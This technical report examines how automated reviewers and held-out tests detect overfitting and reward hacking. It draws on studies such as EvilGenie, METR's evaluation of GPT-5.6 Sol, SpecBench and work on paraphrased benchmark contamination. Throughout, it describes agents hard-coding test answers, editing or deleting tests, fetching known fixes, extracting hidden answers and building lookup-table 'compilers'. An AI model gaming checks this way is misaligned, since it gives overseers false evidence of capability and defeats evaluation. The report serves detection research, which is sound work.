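# Detecting Overfitting and Reward Hacking in Learned Systems with Automated Reviewers

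## What an automated reviewer checks, and the kinds of overfitting it may meet

A learning process makes changes, measures the results and keeps the changes that raise the score. Most machine learning changes the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Other processes change text that a person could read, such as a program, a prompt, a file of written rules, or a harness (the code, prompts and tools that turn a language model into an agent). The learned artifact is whatever the process changes and keeps. Its score can rise without any gain in skill at the task, and developers increasingly check for this with an automated reviewer, also called a judge, critic or monitor. The reviewer is a second language model that reads the learned artifact, or the record of how it was produced, and assesses whether the score is genuine.

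Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 50 mazes, each drawn as a grid of characters, and asks it to write a program that prints "yes" if a path leads from the entrance to the exit and "no" otherwise. A scoring script runs the program on the same 50 mazes, and it gets every answer right. The program may search properly, spreading from the entrance through every open square it can reach. It may instead look up each maze in a table of answers. Or, if whoever generated the mazes made the unsolvable ones by walling in the exit, it may check only the squares next to the exit. All three programs would score 50 out of 50, but only the search would work reliably on mazes from another source.

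In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026), Jiayi Weng had the coding agent Codex write and revise game-playing programs with no neural network in them, a process Weng calls heuristic learning. The agent runs the program, studies logs and video of the failures, edits the code and runs it again. On the Atari game Breakout, the score rose from 387 to 507, then 839, then 864, the maximum. At 387, the program returned the ball reliably but was stuck in a loop that hit no new bricks, so the agent added a rule that shifts the aim when the program hasn't scored for a while. That rule made a real improvement in play, but Weng grants that such code can also overfit to random seeds, details of the environment and loopholes in the tests.

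How much the agent may edit matters for the review. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), which adopts Weng's term, lets the agent revise tests, configuration and memory as well as the program. An agent that can rewrite its own tests can also make them easier. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) lets the agent edit only the controller's source code, while the simulator and the reward function stay fixed.

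### Overfitting and reward hacking

Overfitting is improvement on the tasks used for learning or selection that does not carry over to new tasks of the intended kind. The usual check is a held-out test, a set of tasks kept out of the learning process and used only to measure the result. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026), for example, a coding agent refines its program using feedback from the environment, but the experimenters withhold the evaluation results.

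*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) examined harness evolution, in which a model repeatedly rewrites an agent's harness and keeps the versions that score well. The experimenters evolved harnesses on training tasks, picked the one with the best validation score, and ran it on a separate test set. There, the evolved harness scored 1.2 points higher than the original with Claude Opus 4.6, the same with GPT-5.4, and 1.4 points lower with GPT-5.4 mini. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the problem of gains that vanish on new tasks.

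Reward hacking means obtaining a high score by exploiting the measurement instead of doing the task. It is possible because most scores are proxies for the real goal. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) gives the example of unit tests, which are a proxy for working code. A system can overfit or reward hack without intending to.

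The table of 50 mazes fits both definitions, since it exploits the reuse of the same mazes and fails on new ones. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an evolved harness scored 100 on every measure over 30 secure-coding tasks, while the original had a combined score of 46.7. The paper calls the score an artifact and classes the case as reward hacking, but it attributes the score to rules that could not transfer to other tasks, which is overfitting. Rogero also classes a case from a 2018 study as reward hacking. Models trained to find pneumonia in chest scans had learned to recognise hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

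Overfitting and reward hacking can also occur separately. A maze program with thresholds that happen to suit the 50 mazes has overfitted even if the agent never looked at how the scoring works. An agent that edits the scoring script to print "50" has hacked the reward, and the hack works just as well on new mazes scored by the same script, so a held-out test would give another perfect score.

Where reward hacking begins is partly a matter of choice. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts an agent as hacking if it alters the test files, even if its answer is correct, but not if it only reads them. A researcher who judged by the outcome instead of the action would get a different rate of hacking from the same records.

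### The review step

A reviewer can work only from what it receives. A full package would hold the artifact, the test items with their answers, the scores, a log of earlier attempts, and the trajectory, which is the complete record of the agent's reasoning, commands, outputs and edits. Many reviewers get far less. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a judge receives the correct answer to a mathematics problem and one "concept", a hint meant to guide a solver. It must reply "yes" if the hint states the answer or an equivalent value, and "no" otherwise. It must not solve the problem itself, and it must pass partial setups that stop short of the final value. A judge that follows these instructions correctly will therefore pass a hint that leaves the solver one line from the answer.

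*HarnessCompass* (2026) accepts only harness edits that are task-agnostic, meaning not tied to any particular task. *Evo-Bench* (2026) audits how the harness was produced as well as the harness itself. It lets the model that rewrites the harness see expected answers and validation scores, which the model needs to diagnose failures. The audit checks whether protected information reached the harness at run time, whether the model searched for the benchmark's answer files, and whether it tried to conceal evidence. It also keeps tool calls and snapshots of the harness for later inspection.

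After a rejection, the system can keep the previous version, count the run as a failure, or return the criticism to the agent to act on. Developers can also subtract a penalty from the training reward, which then favours whatever gets past the reviewer. Some findings don't warrant a rejection. *FrogNano* (2026), a project that trains a small coding model, treats downloading the official fix for the bug the agent was asked to fix as conclusive evidence of reward hacking, but if the agent claims that tests pass and the record contains no passing run, the detector only notes this for reporting.

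### Six kinds of fault

The faults a reviewer may meet can be sorted into six kinds. The grouping is this report's own and follows where the evidence lies.

A verbatim answer is a test answer stored unchanged in the artifact, like the table of mazes. One agent in the escalation-channels study read the expected outputs in the test-case file and wrote code that returned them for the matching inputs.

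A paraphrased answer gives the same content in different words. For example, a language model might read a file of notes before it tackles each maze, and the notes might contain the line "the spiral with a gap in its south wall has a way out". A text search for the maze would not find this line, so a reviewer has to notice that it describes one of the 50 mazes.

A structurally encoded answer is built into the artifact's branches, thresholds, ordering or templates and does not appear anywhere as text. The maze program, for example, could print "no" for any grid with more than 41 walls and an odd width, with similar conditions added until it gets all 50 mazes right. Weng's experiments contain a real example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where one run reached 400 points with a program that plays back a route of 86 prepared action sequences, almost without regard to what is on the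 screen. Weng presents this as a boundary case and warns against reading it as a general solution. Early versions of the program for the shooting game VizDoom also had branches for particular seeds, but the final version does not.

A benchmark-specific shortcut is a rule that works on every task in one benchmark because of how its makers built it, but fails outside that benchmark. Looking only at the squares around the exit is one example. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, found another in OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury bulletins. In those documents, the next non-blank line after a statement of units (such as "in millions") begins a table 95.2% of the time, so a harness can tell the model to look for units just above a table. They count this as a shortcut because the task does not require it, whereas an instruction to keep track of units would be fair.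 One could object that a clerk who handled these bulletins every day would pick up the same habit. Whether the shortcut is a fault depends on whether "tasks of the kind intended" means Treasury bulletins in their present layout or financial documents in general, and a reviewer cannot know which unless someone tells it.

Held-out tasks do little to reveal overfitting to a benchmark, because they come from the same makers as the other tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes a controller for ALFWorld, a simulated household, that contains no language model and still succeeds in 93.3% of held-out games. The same objects and rules recur in every split of the benchmark.

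Selection overfitting comes from trying many candidates and keeping the highest score, which may be partly luck. If an agent writes 1,000 maze programs that answer by coin flip, the best of them will typically get about 36 of the 50 mazes right, but only about half right on fresh mazes. The chosen program looks no different from the other 999. In Weng's Atari results, the way scores are summarized affects which method appears to win. Codex ran six searches per game, three for each of two input modes. The median score, measured relative to a human baseline for each game, was 0.83 with the better input mode for each game and 1.18 with the best single run. A standard reinforcement-learning program in the same comparison scored 0.98. Part of the rise from 0.83 to 1.18 may be real, since some of the programs may well be better than others, but measuring how much would take fresh runs. Weng says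 that the higher figure does not replace a strict comparison.

The last kind is tampering with the scorer or fetching the answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, lists changed settings for which tests run, weakened assertions, and copies of the official patch as signs of it in software tasks. Fetching is hard to see in the finished work, because a copied fix can be identical to one the agent worked out, but the record of the agent's steps, called a trajectory, can show where the fix came from. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor had an auditor model read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful trajectories.

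| Kind of fault | Where the best evidence lies | What it looks like in the maze example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim answer | The artifact alone if the answers stand out, otherwise the artifact beside the test items | A list of 50 grids, each with "yes" or "no" |
| Paraphrased answer | The artifact beside the test items | A note that describes one test maze in words |
| Structurally encoded answer | The artifact beside the test items, then behaviour on other tasks | Wall-count conditions that fit exactly these 50 mazes |
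| Benchmark-specific shortcut | Only behaviour on tasks built in another way, unless the reviewer knows how the makers built the benchmark | A check of the squares around the exit |
| Selection overfitting | The log of all attempts, then behaviour on other tasks | 1,000 attempts behind one reported score |
| Tampering or fetching | The trajectory, and sometimes the artifact | A command that opens the answer file or edits the scoring script |

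A reviewer that sees only the finished program is unlikely to detect the faults in the last two rows, however capable it is. The wording of its task further limits what it can detect. For example, the blind audit in *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) counts rules tied to literal benchmark tokens, and such a count would miss a numerical threshold that has the same effect. A reviewer's coverage consists of the kinds of fault it can detect and how often it detects each.

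### Recall, false alarms and base rates

Recall is the share of real faults that a reviewer flags. Testers often estimate it by planting labelled faults, hacks or leaks. The false positive rate is the share of honest work that the reviewer flags. Testers need both figures, because a reviewer that rejects everything has perfect recall. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models both reject correct code and accept faulty code, and that more elaborate prompts can make them more critical of correct code.

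What a flag is worth also depends on the base rate, the share of hacks among the artifacts under review. Take 1,000 artifacts, of which 20 are hacks, and a reviewer with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 18 hacks and misses 2. It also flags 5% of the 980 honest artifacts, which makes 49 false alarms. Of its 67 flags, 18 are right, or 27%. In general, with base rate $p$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of right flags is

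$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

If 800 of the 1,000 artifacts are hacks instead, the same reviewer catches 720 of them and raises 10 false alarms, so nearly 99% of its flags are right. But it also approves 80 hacks along with 190 honest artifacts, so about 30% of what it approves is bad, compared with 0.2% before. A developer who trusts its flags when hacks are rare, or its approvals when hacks are common, will therefore go wrong. Even a low share of missed hacks gives no statistical guarantee about new tasks.

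Both base rates have some counterpart in practice. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions in which nearly 2% contained severe misbehaviour, such as false claims of success, and an early version of one benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack in about 80% of its tries. The rate also varies by model. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026). These figures measure different things under different conditions, so none can serve as the base rate for another project.

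### One model, three time horizons

Detecting reward hacking can determine what we conclude from a model's test results. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier AI models, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 2026).

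METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

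METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR published a later capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in November.

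Even the 11.3-hour estimate depends on METR having identified hacks correctly. A hack that METR missed still counts as a success and raises the estimate, while an honest success wrongly flagged as a hack counts as a failure and lowers it.

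## Hard-coded test answers in programs: the EvilGenie benchmark

Copying test answers unchanged into a program should be the easiest kind of overfitting for a reviewer to find, because the answers are visible in the code. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tests how well language models find it and compares them with two cheaper methods. The benchmark gives coding agents hard problems and plenty of opportunity to cheat, then runs all three detectors on their submissions.

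### The benchmark and its three detectors

Gabor and colleagues built EvilGenie from 154 "hard" problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The agent works in a folder with four files: the problem statement, a template for the solution, a list of test cases with their expected outputs, and a script that runs the solution on those cases. It can read, edit and run all of them. When a test fails, the script prints the input and the expected output, so the agent can see expected outputs without opening the list. The agent has ten minutes and no web search.

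Nine of the problems are ambiguous, meaning their tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. In one problem, any pair (A, 1) is a valid answer for the input 1, but the tests accept only (20250126, 1). A program that doesn't hard-code this answer has almost no chance of passing that test. The researchers therefore report these nine problems separately from the other 145.

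Gabor and colleagues count hard-coding as reward hacking, whether the agent writes the answers into the code or makes the program read them from the test file as it runs. Editing the tests or the script also counts. A third category, the heuristic solution, covers programs that don't solve the problem in general but use a structured method that passes many of the tests. In one example, Claude Code wrote a program that tries every possibility for inputs up to 3 and prints 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably have the answer 0. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, since it could be the agent's best effort at a problem it can't solve. It is still a form of overfitting, because the rule fits the tests without solving the general problem.

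The first detector is a set of held-out tests. Before the agent starts, the researchers remove a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. They flag any program that passes all the visible tests and fails at least one hidden test. The second detector flags any change to the test files, including deletion. The third is a language model judge that reads the problem statement and the final program and labels the program as reward hacking, a heuristic, or a legitimate attempt. The judge is not given the test cases or the agent's trajectory.

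### How often the agents hacked

The main experiment used three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These companies have since released much stronger models, so the reward hacking rates are mainly useful as context for evaluating the detectors.

| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
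| Legitimate and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Legitimate but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Edited test files before the final test run | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted test files after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Hard-coded answers, on the nine ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

All rows except the last refer to the 145 unambiguous problems. Hard-coding was rare on these problems, with one case from Codex, three from Claude Code and none from Gemini. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex did it four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini twice. If heuristics counted as hacks, Claude Code's rate on the unambiguous problems would be about 23% instead of 2%.

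In a second experiment, Gabor and colleagues ran seven models in one standard harness, with GPT-5 as the only judge. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked unusually often on unambiguous problems, while o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more on ambiguous ones. The hacking rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models as they improved. However, the researchers point out that the models got better at the same problems, so hacking may have moved to harder tasks instead of declining.

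### What the judge and the held-out tests caught

To measure the detectors, the researchers reviewed by hand every submission that at least one detector had flagged, counting each of several judges as a detector. They added the submissions that GPT-5 had labelled heuristic even though they passed all tests. This came to 27 cases. They then compared seven models as judges on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code.

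For the unambiguous problems, the reported errors and percentages convert to these counts:

| Detector | Hacks caught, out of 4 | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (new) | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 1 |
| Held-out tests | 2 | 6 (3 legitimate attempts, 3 heuristics) |
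| Edit detection | 0 | 0 |

Gabor and colleagues conclude from results like these that the judge is highly effective in unambiguous cases and that held-out tests add very little. Whenever a program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one and GPT-5 judged it legitimate, the human reviewer agreed with GPT-5. Each of these programs failed just one hidden test, either because it was correct but too slow for a large test or because it missed an unusual case. The hidden tests therefore raised false alarms on these problems and found no hack that GPT-5 had missed.

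Across all three agents and 154 problems, the held-out rule flagged 14 submissions: seven hacks, three heuristics and four honest mistakes. It missed another seven hacks. Codex and Claude Code did not edit or delete any test files, so edit detection found nothing in their work. With Gemini, it found one edit and five deletions. The deletions gained Gemini nothing because it made them only after its programs had passed, apparently out of a habit of cleaning up test files.

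Four hacks are too few to establish a judge's recall. A judge that catches only half of all hacks would still catch four out of four one time in sixteen. Larger tests have found lower recall. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), four judges each read 1,577 coding responses. Their recall ranged from 67% to 87%, and their false positive rates from 3.5% to 11%. Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in large codebases than in contest programs, which are short and have one clear purpose. They cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that gives agents deliberately wrong tests, where judges did much worse on tasks from real software projects than on contest problems.

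Even the best judges made mistakes on the ambiguous problems. GPT-5 missed two hacks and raised two false alarms. Both misses involved an incorrect test case. In one problem, the test case for the input 27 had the expected output "3 0", although the problem called for positive integers. Codex, which also runs on GPT-5, added special logic to pass the faulty tests. The judge had no access to the tests, so the special logic looked like an ordinary bug. One false alarm involved a program that calculated the right number and then printed it with exactly the number of decimals needed to pass the tests. The researchers did not count this as hacking because it affected only the format, though a stricter reviewer could reasonably disagree.

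The paper counts 12 hacks by Codex and Claude Code in total, but for each judge, the flags minus the false alarms plus the misses give a total of 11. GPT-5's overall miss rate is therefore 16.7% using the paper's total and about 18% using 11, and both rates are imprecise because there are so few cases.

A judge with access to the tests could probably have caught the two hacks that GPT-5 missed. A simple program can also help find hard-coded answers. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, extracts every number and piece of quoted text from the agent's changes and looks for the same values in the tests. Someone then has to decide which matches are suspicious, since a shared checksum is much stronger evidence of hard-coding than a shared 0. This method finds verbatim answers but misses programs that open the test file as they run, because they contain no answers to match.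 *TestJack* lists opening the test file as a separate behavior to look for.

### When the detectors disagree

Gemini's one edit to the test script shows how a hack can pass the held-out tests. After a failed run, Gemini decided that the script handled input and output wrongly, so it rewrote that part and also removed the time limit. The researchers classed this as reward hacking, but the program Gemini submitted was correct and passed every test under the original script, including the held-out ones. Those tests correctly indicated that the program worked but could not reveal the changes to the script, so whether they failed here depends on what they are for.

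The three heuristic solutions by Claude Code that passed every test are a more serious problem, because those programs were wrong. They exploited LiveCodeBench's uneven choice of test cases, and the hidden cases were uneven in the same way because they came from the same pool. More hidden cases from that pool might not have helped. Agent harnesses can pass held-out tests and still overfit for a similar reason. On the ambiguous problems, each of the three agents also produced one outright hack that passed all the tests.

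Correctness tests can miss many more hacks when the goal is speed. In *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) examine GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make existing code run faster. They report that on average about 30% of a model's solutions were hacks, and that 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests. Some programs stored the results of earlier calls so that repeated calls looked fast.

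Other hacks in EvilGenie failed even the visible tests. Claude Code hard-coded answers in three attempts on unambiguous problems, covering only a few of the answers each time, and two of the three failed visible tests according to the paper's table. In many such cases it then tried a real solution. The held-out rule ignores any program that fails a visible test, so only a judge could find these hacks. They matter to someone who wants to know how often a model tries to cheat, but hardly matter to a developer who only wants to keep false successes off a leaderboard, because the programs failed anyway. Gabor and colleagues therefore suggest held-out tests as a low-effort first filter for blatant hacks, but warn that a study of how often models hack cannot start by discarding every program that failed.

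### The limit of the human check

Human reviewers looked at the flagged submissions but only spot-checked the rest, so the hacking rates are lower bounds. The judges may also be less accurate than they appear, because a hack that every detector missed counts as honest work. GPT-5 had perfect recall on unambiguous problems, but this means only that the other detectors didn't lead reviewers to any hack that GPT-5 had missed.

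Gabor and colleagues consider it unlikely that an illegitimate program would pass all the tests and also get past the judge. That seems fair for programs that pass the tests. For hacks that fail the visible tests, though, the judges are the only real check, and if they share a blind spot, adding more judges will not reveal it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which agreed on 93.6% of runs. Humans then labeled a set of mostly difficult cases. The two judges agreed with each other in 23 of these but matched the human label in only 18 of the 23, which shows that two judges can agree and both be wrong. Because the cases were chosen for their difficulty, the result is weak evidence of the judges' overall accuracy.

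*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by placing a solution and the held-out tests where an agent could find them, and flagging any agent that opens them. Every flag is correct, but the method misses all other hacks, so its rates are also lower bounds.

### SpecBench and the gap between visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, avoid having to label individual programs at all. They give an agent a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, and let it improve its program over many steps. Then they run hidden tests. If $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that the program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ is the share of hidden ones, the "reward hacking gap" is

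$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}.$$

In EvilGenie the hidden tests are a random sample of the same cases, whereas in SpecBench each visible test checks one feature and the hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may ask for all three in one query. A program that fully meets the specification should have a gap of zero, because the specification requires such combinations and the researchers have a reference program for every task that passes both sets of tests.

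The 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues tested Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode in roughly 2,000 runs. Each agent worked inside a search program that prompted it for new versions and selected which to develop further.

Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps between the two scores of about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. The average gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but even the strongest models had some gap. The gap also grew with task length. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. The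 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. However, length alone is a poor predictor of the gap, since the fit has an $R^2$ of only 0.21.

When asked to write a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input by its hash, a short code computed from the text, and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

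In the database task, one program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written working code for each feature, but the pieces did not share information, so grouping by a column from a joined table failed. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate hacking and that deliberate exploits were rare overall. Most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores came from features that did not work together and unusual cases that the programs did not handle. In EvilGenie, a judge would probably label such a program a legitimate attempt with bugs.

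The formula gives both programs a large gap, and telling them apart would require a reviewer. Zhao and colleagues define any positive gap as reward hacking, but one of their own cases makes this hard to accept. They tested Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision and without any use of SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs it should have rejected. Zhao and colleagues argue that the compiler had been optimised for another test suite, which never checks invalid programs. This is plausibly overfitting to that suite, but it means that a gap of this size can arise without any exploitation of SpecBench's own tests.

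Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones did not reliably close the gap. With combined-feature tests added, the gap in the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so those agents could combine the features when the visible tests required it. In the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and in several other tasks it barely changed. The researchers think the combinations in those tasks are hard to program, in which case part of the gap reflects difficulty.

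A small gap can also be misleading. Some of the compilers had a gap of zero because they did not work and failed both sets of tests. An agent that copied a finished compiler from elsewhere would also have a gap near zero, with high scores on both. The gap is useful for measuring how far the visible score overstates performance on the hidden tests, whatever the cause. Someone has to read the code or the trajectory to determine whether the cause was hacking.

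### Proxy and real scores in self-improving code agents

The same four researchers had earlier used a similar comparison in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement. An agent edits a program for 100 steps, trying to raise a public score that serves as a proxy for the real goal. The researchers then measure a private score that is closer to that goal. They count a run as reward hacking if the public score improves and the private one does not.

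The experiments used two benchmarks. In 43 Kernel-Bench tasks, the agent speeds up a GPU kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. The public score is the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score is the training speed of a whole model that uses it. In ten ALE-Bench tasks on problems such as scheduling and packing, the public score covers a limited set of test cases and the private score covers the full hidden set. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task three times in each of five configurations.

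Overall, 73.8% of the Kernel-Bench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs improved the public score without improving the private one. In the basic configuration, the Kernel-Bench rates were 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex. GPT-5.1-Codex had the highest rate on ALE-Bench, at 55.7%, but the differences there are uncertain because there are so few tasks. On Kernel-Bench, the share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents make most of their genuine improvements early, and that later changes increasingly help only the public score.

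Many of these cases may involve no exploit. If a kernel accounts for 2% of a model's training time, doubling its speed saves 1% of the total. A noisy measurement could easily miss that saving, and the run would then count as hacking even though the kernel is twice as fast. On ALE-Bench, the researchers equate reward hacking with overfitting to the public test cases.

Four of the five configurations included a kind of reviewer, called retrospection. At certain points the model looked over its past edits and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, that criticism was added to its later prompts, but it did not have to discard the edit. On Kernel-Bench, the hacking rate was 78.5% without these reviews and 61.5% when each step had a 15% chance of triggering one. A 10% or 20% chance brought no improvement. It is hard to see why only the middle setting would work,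 so the drop may be partly luck. Reviews after each new best public score lowered the rate to 59.1% on Kernel-Bench but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

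## Paraphrased test items in training data

The hard-coded answers in EvilGenie were visible in the code, but nobody can read answers stored in a model's weights, so the best place to look for them is the training data. Developers usually screen for contamination, the presence of test items in that data, by searching for the test's wording. A paraphrased question can get past this search and still teach the model the answer. Paraphrasing can also hide answers in prompts and skill files, but a reviewer can read those directly.

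If the developer gives a reviewer the training data along with the test items, a language model can find most paraphrases. An outsider usually has only the finished model and must infer from its behaviour what it trained on, which is much less reliable.

### Reading the training data beside the test items

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that paraphrases easily defeat a search for shared text. OpenAI had counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. The researchers used a strong language model to rewrite the items of three benchmarks, asking for another version whenever an overlap search still found a match. They then trained small open models on the rewrites.

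After training on paraphrased test items, Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions and answer options also raised Llama 2 13B's score on the English originals, to 80.9%.

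One GSM-8K problem is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day. In the rewritten version, the ducks "produce" eggs instead of laying them, and breakfast becomes a "morning meal". The two versions share at most four words in a row, such as "muffins for her friends", or about 25 characters. Both of OpenAI's rules would therefore classify the rewrite as clean.

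The usual alternative is an embedding search, which converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and flags any pair whose similarity is above a threshold. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the two duck problems should come out close together, but so might two different problems about selling food at a market. No single threshold suits every subject. In the MMLU data, a threshold of 0.4 would raise many false alarms in abstract algebra, while 0.8 would make rewritten sociology questions hard to find. A language model given both duck problems can check whether the quantities and the question are the same.

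Yang and colleagues combined the last two methods in their LLM decontaminator. For each test item, an embedding search retrieves the $k$ most similar training items, and GPT-4 then judges whether each one is the same question as the test item. With $k=1$, the search reduces the number of comparisons needed to check HumanEval against a training set of 20,000 items from about 3.3 million to 164.

The researchers tested the detectors on sets of 200 pairs. Half the pairs were a test item with its rewrite, and the other half were random. The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flags that are right. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on these sets.

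| Detector | MMLU, reworded | MMLU, in Chinese | HumanEval, reworded Python | HumanEval, in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 10 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings (Multi-QA BERT) | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 | 0.938 | 0.774 |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

The ranges cover three MMLU subjects. In two, embeddings alone did slightly better than the decontaminator on reworded English, so the main advantage of adding GPT-4 is consistency across subjects and languages.

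Two features of the test exaggerate the contrast. The zeros in the first row follow from the design, because the researchers kept only rewrites that an overlap search had missed. The random pairs also made false alarms easy to avoid. In real use, GPT-4 receives the most similar items in the training set, and many of these will be different questions on the same topic. The embedding search can also miss a paraphrase. If it doesn't rank a translated program among the top $k$, GPT-4 never compares it.

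In real training sets, the decontaminator flagged matches for 18.9% of HumanEval in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of public code, and for 12.8% in CodeAlpaca, which an OpenAI model had generated. It also flagged matches for 15.4% of the MATH benchmark's test questions in MATHInstruct, a maths training set. A developer can therefore unintentionally contaminate a model by training it on text that another model wrote.

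It is unclear whether some of these matches should count as contamination. One HumanEval task asks for a function that sums the numbers from 1 to $n$, and CodeAlpaca contains the same exercise. Any beginner's programming course might contain it too, so the match does not show that anyone copied the test. A harder case is a pair of GSM-8K problems about the ages of three family members. One is in the training set and the other is in the test set, and they differ mainly in their names and numbers. A model could learn the solution from the training problem and fill in the numbers from the test problem. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is contamination, but a reviewer that bars benchmark data from training sets, as in Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers, has to decide whether to allow such problems.

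### Code with the same behaviour and different text

Two programs can have almost no text in common and still do the same thing. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, by Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), looks for models that reproduce the logic of a training function in different code. They were concerned with leaks of proprietary code rather than benchmark scores, but the same comparison applies to rewritten test items.

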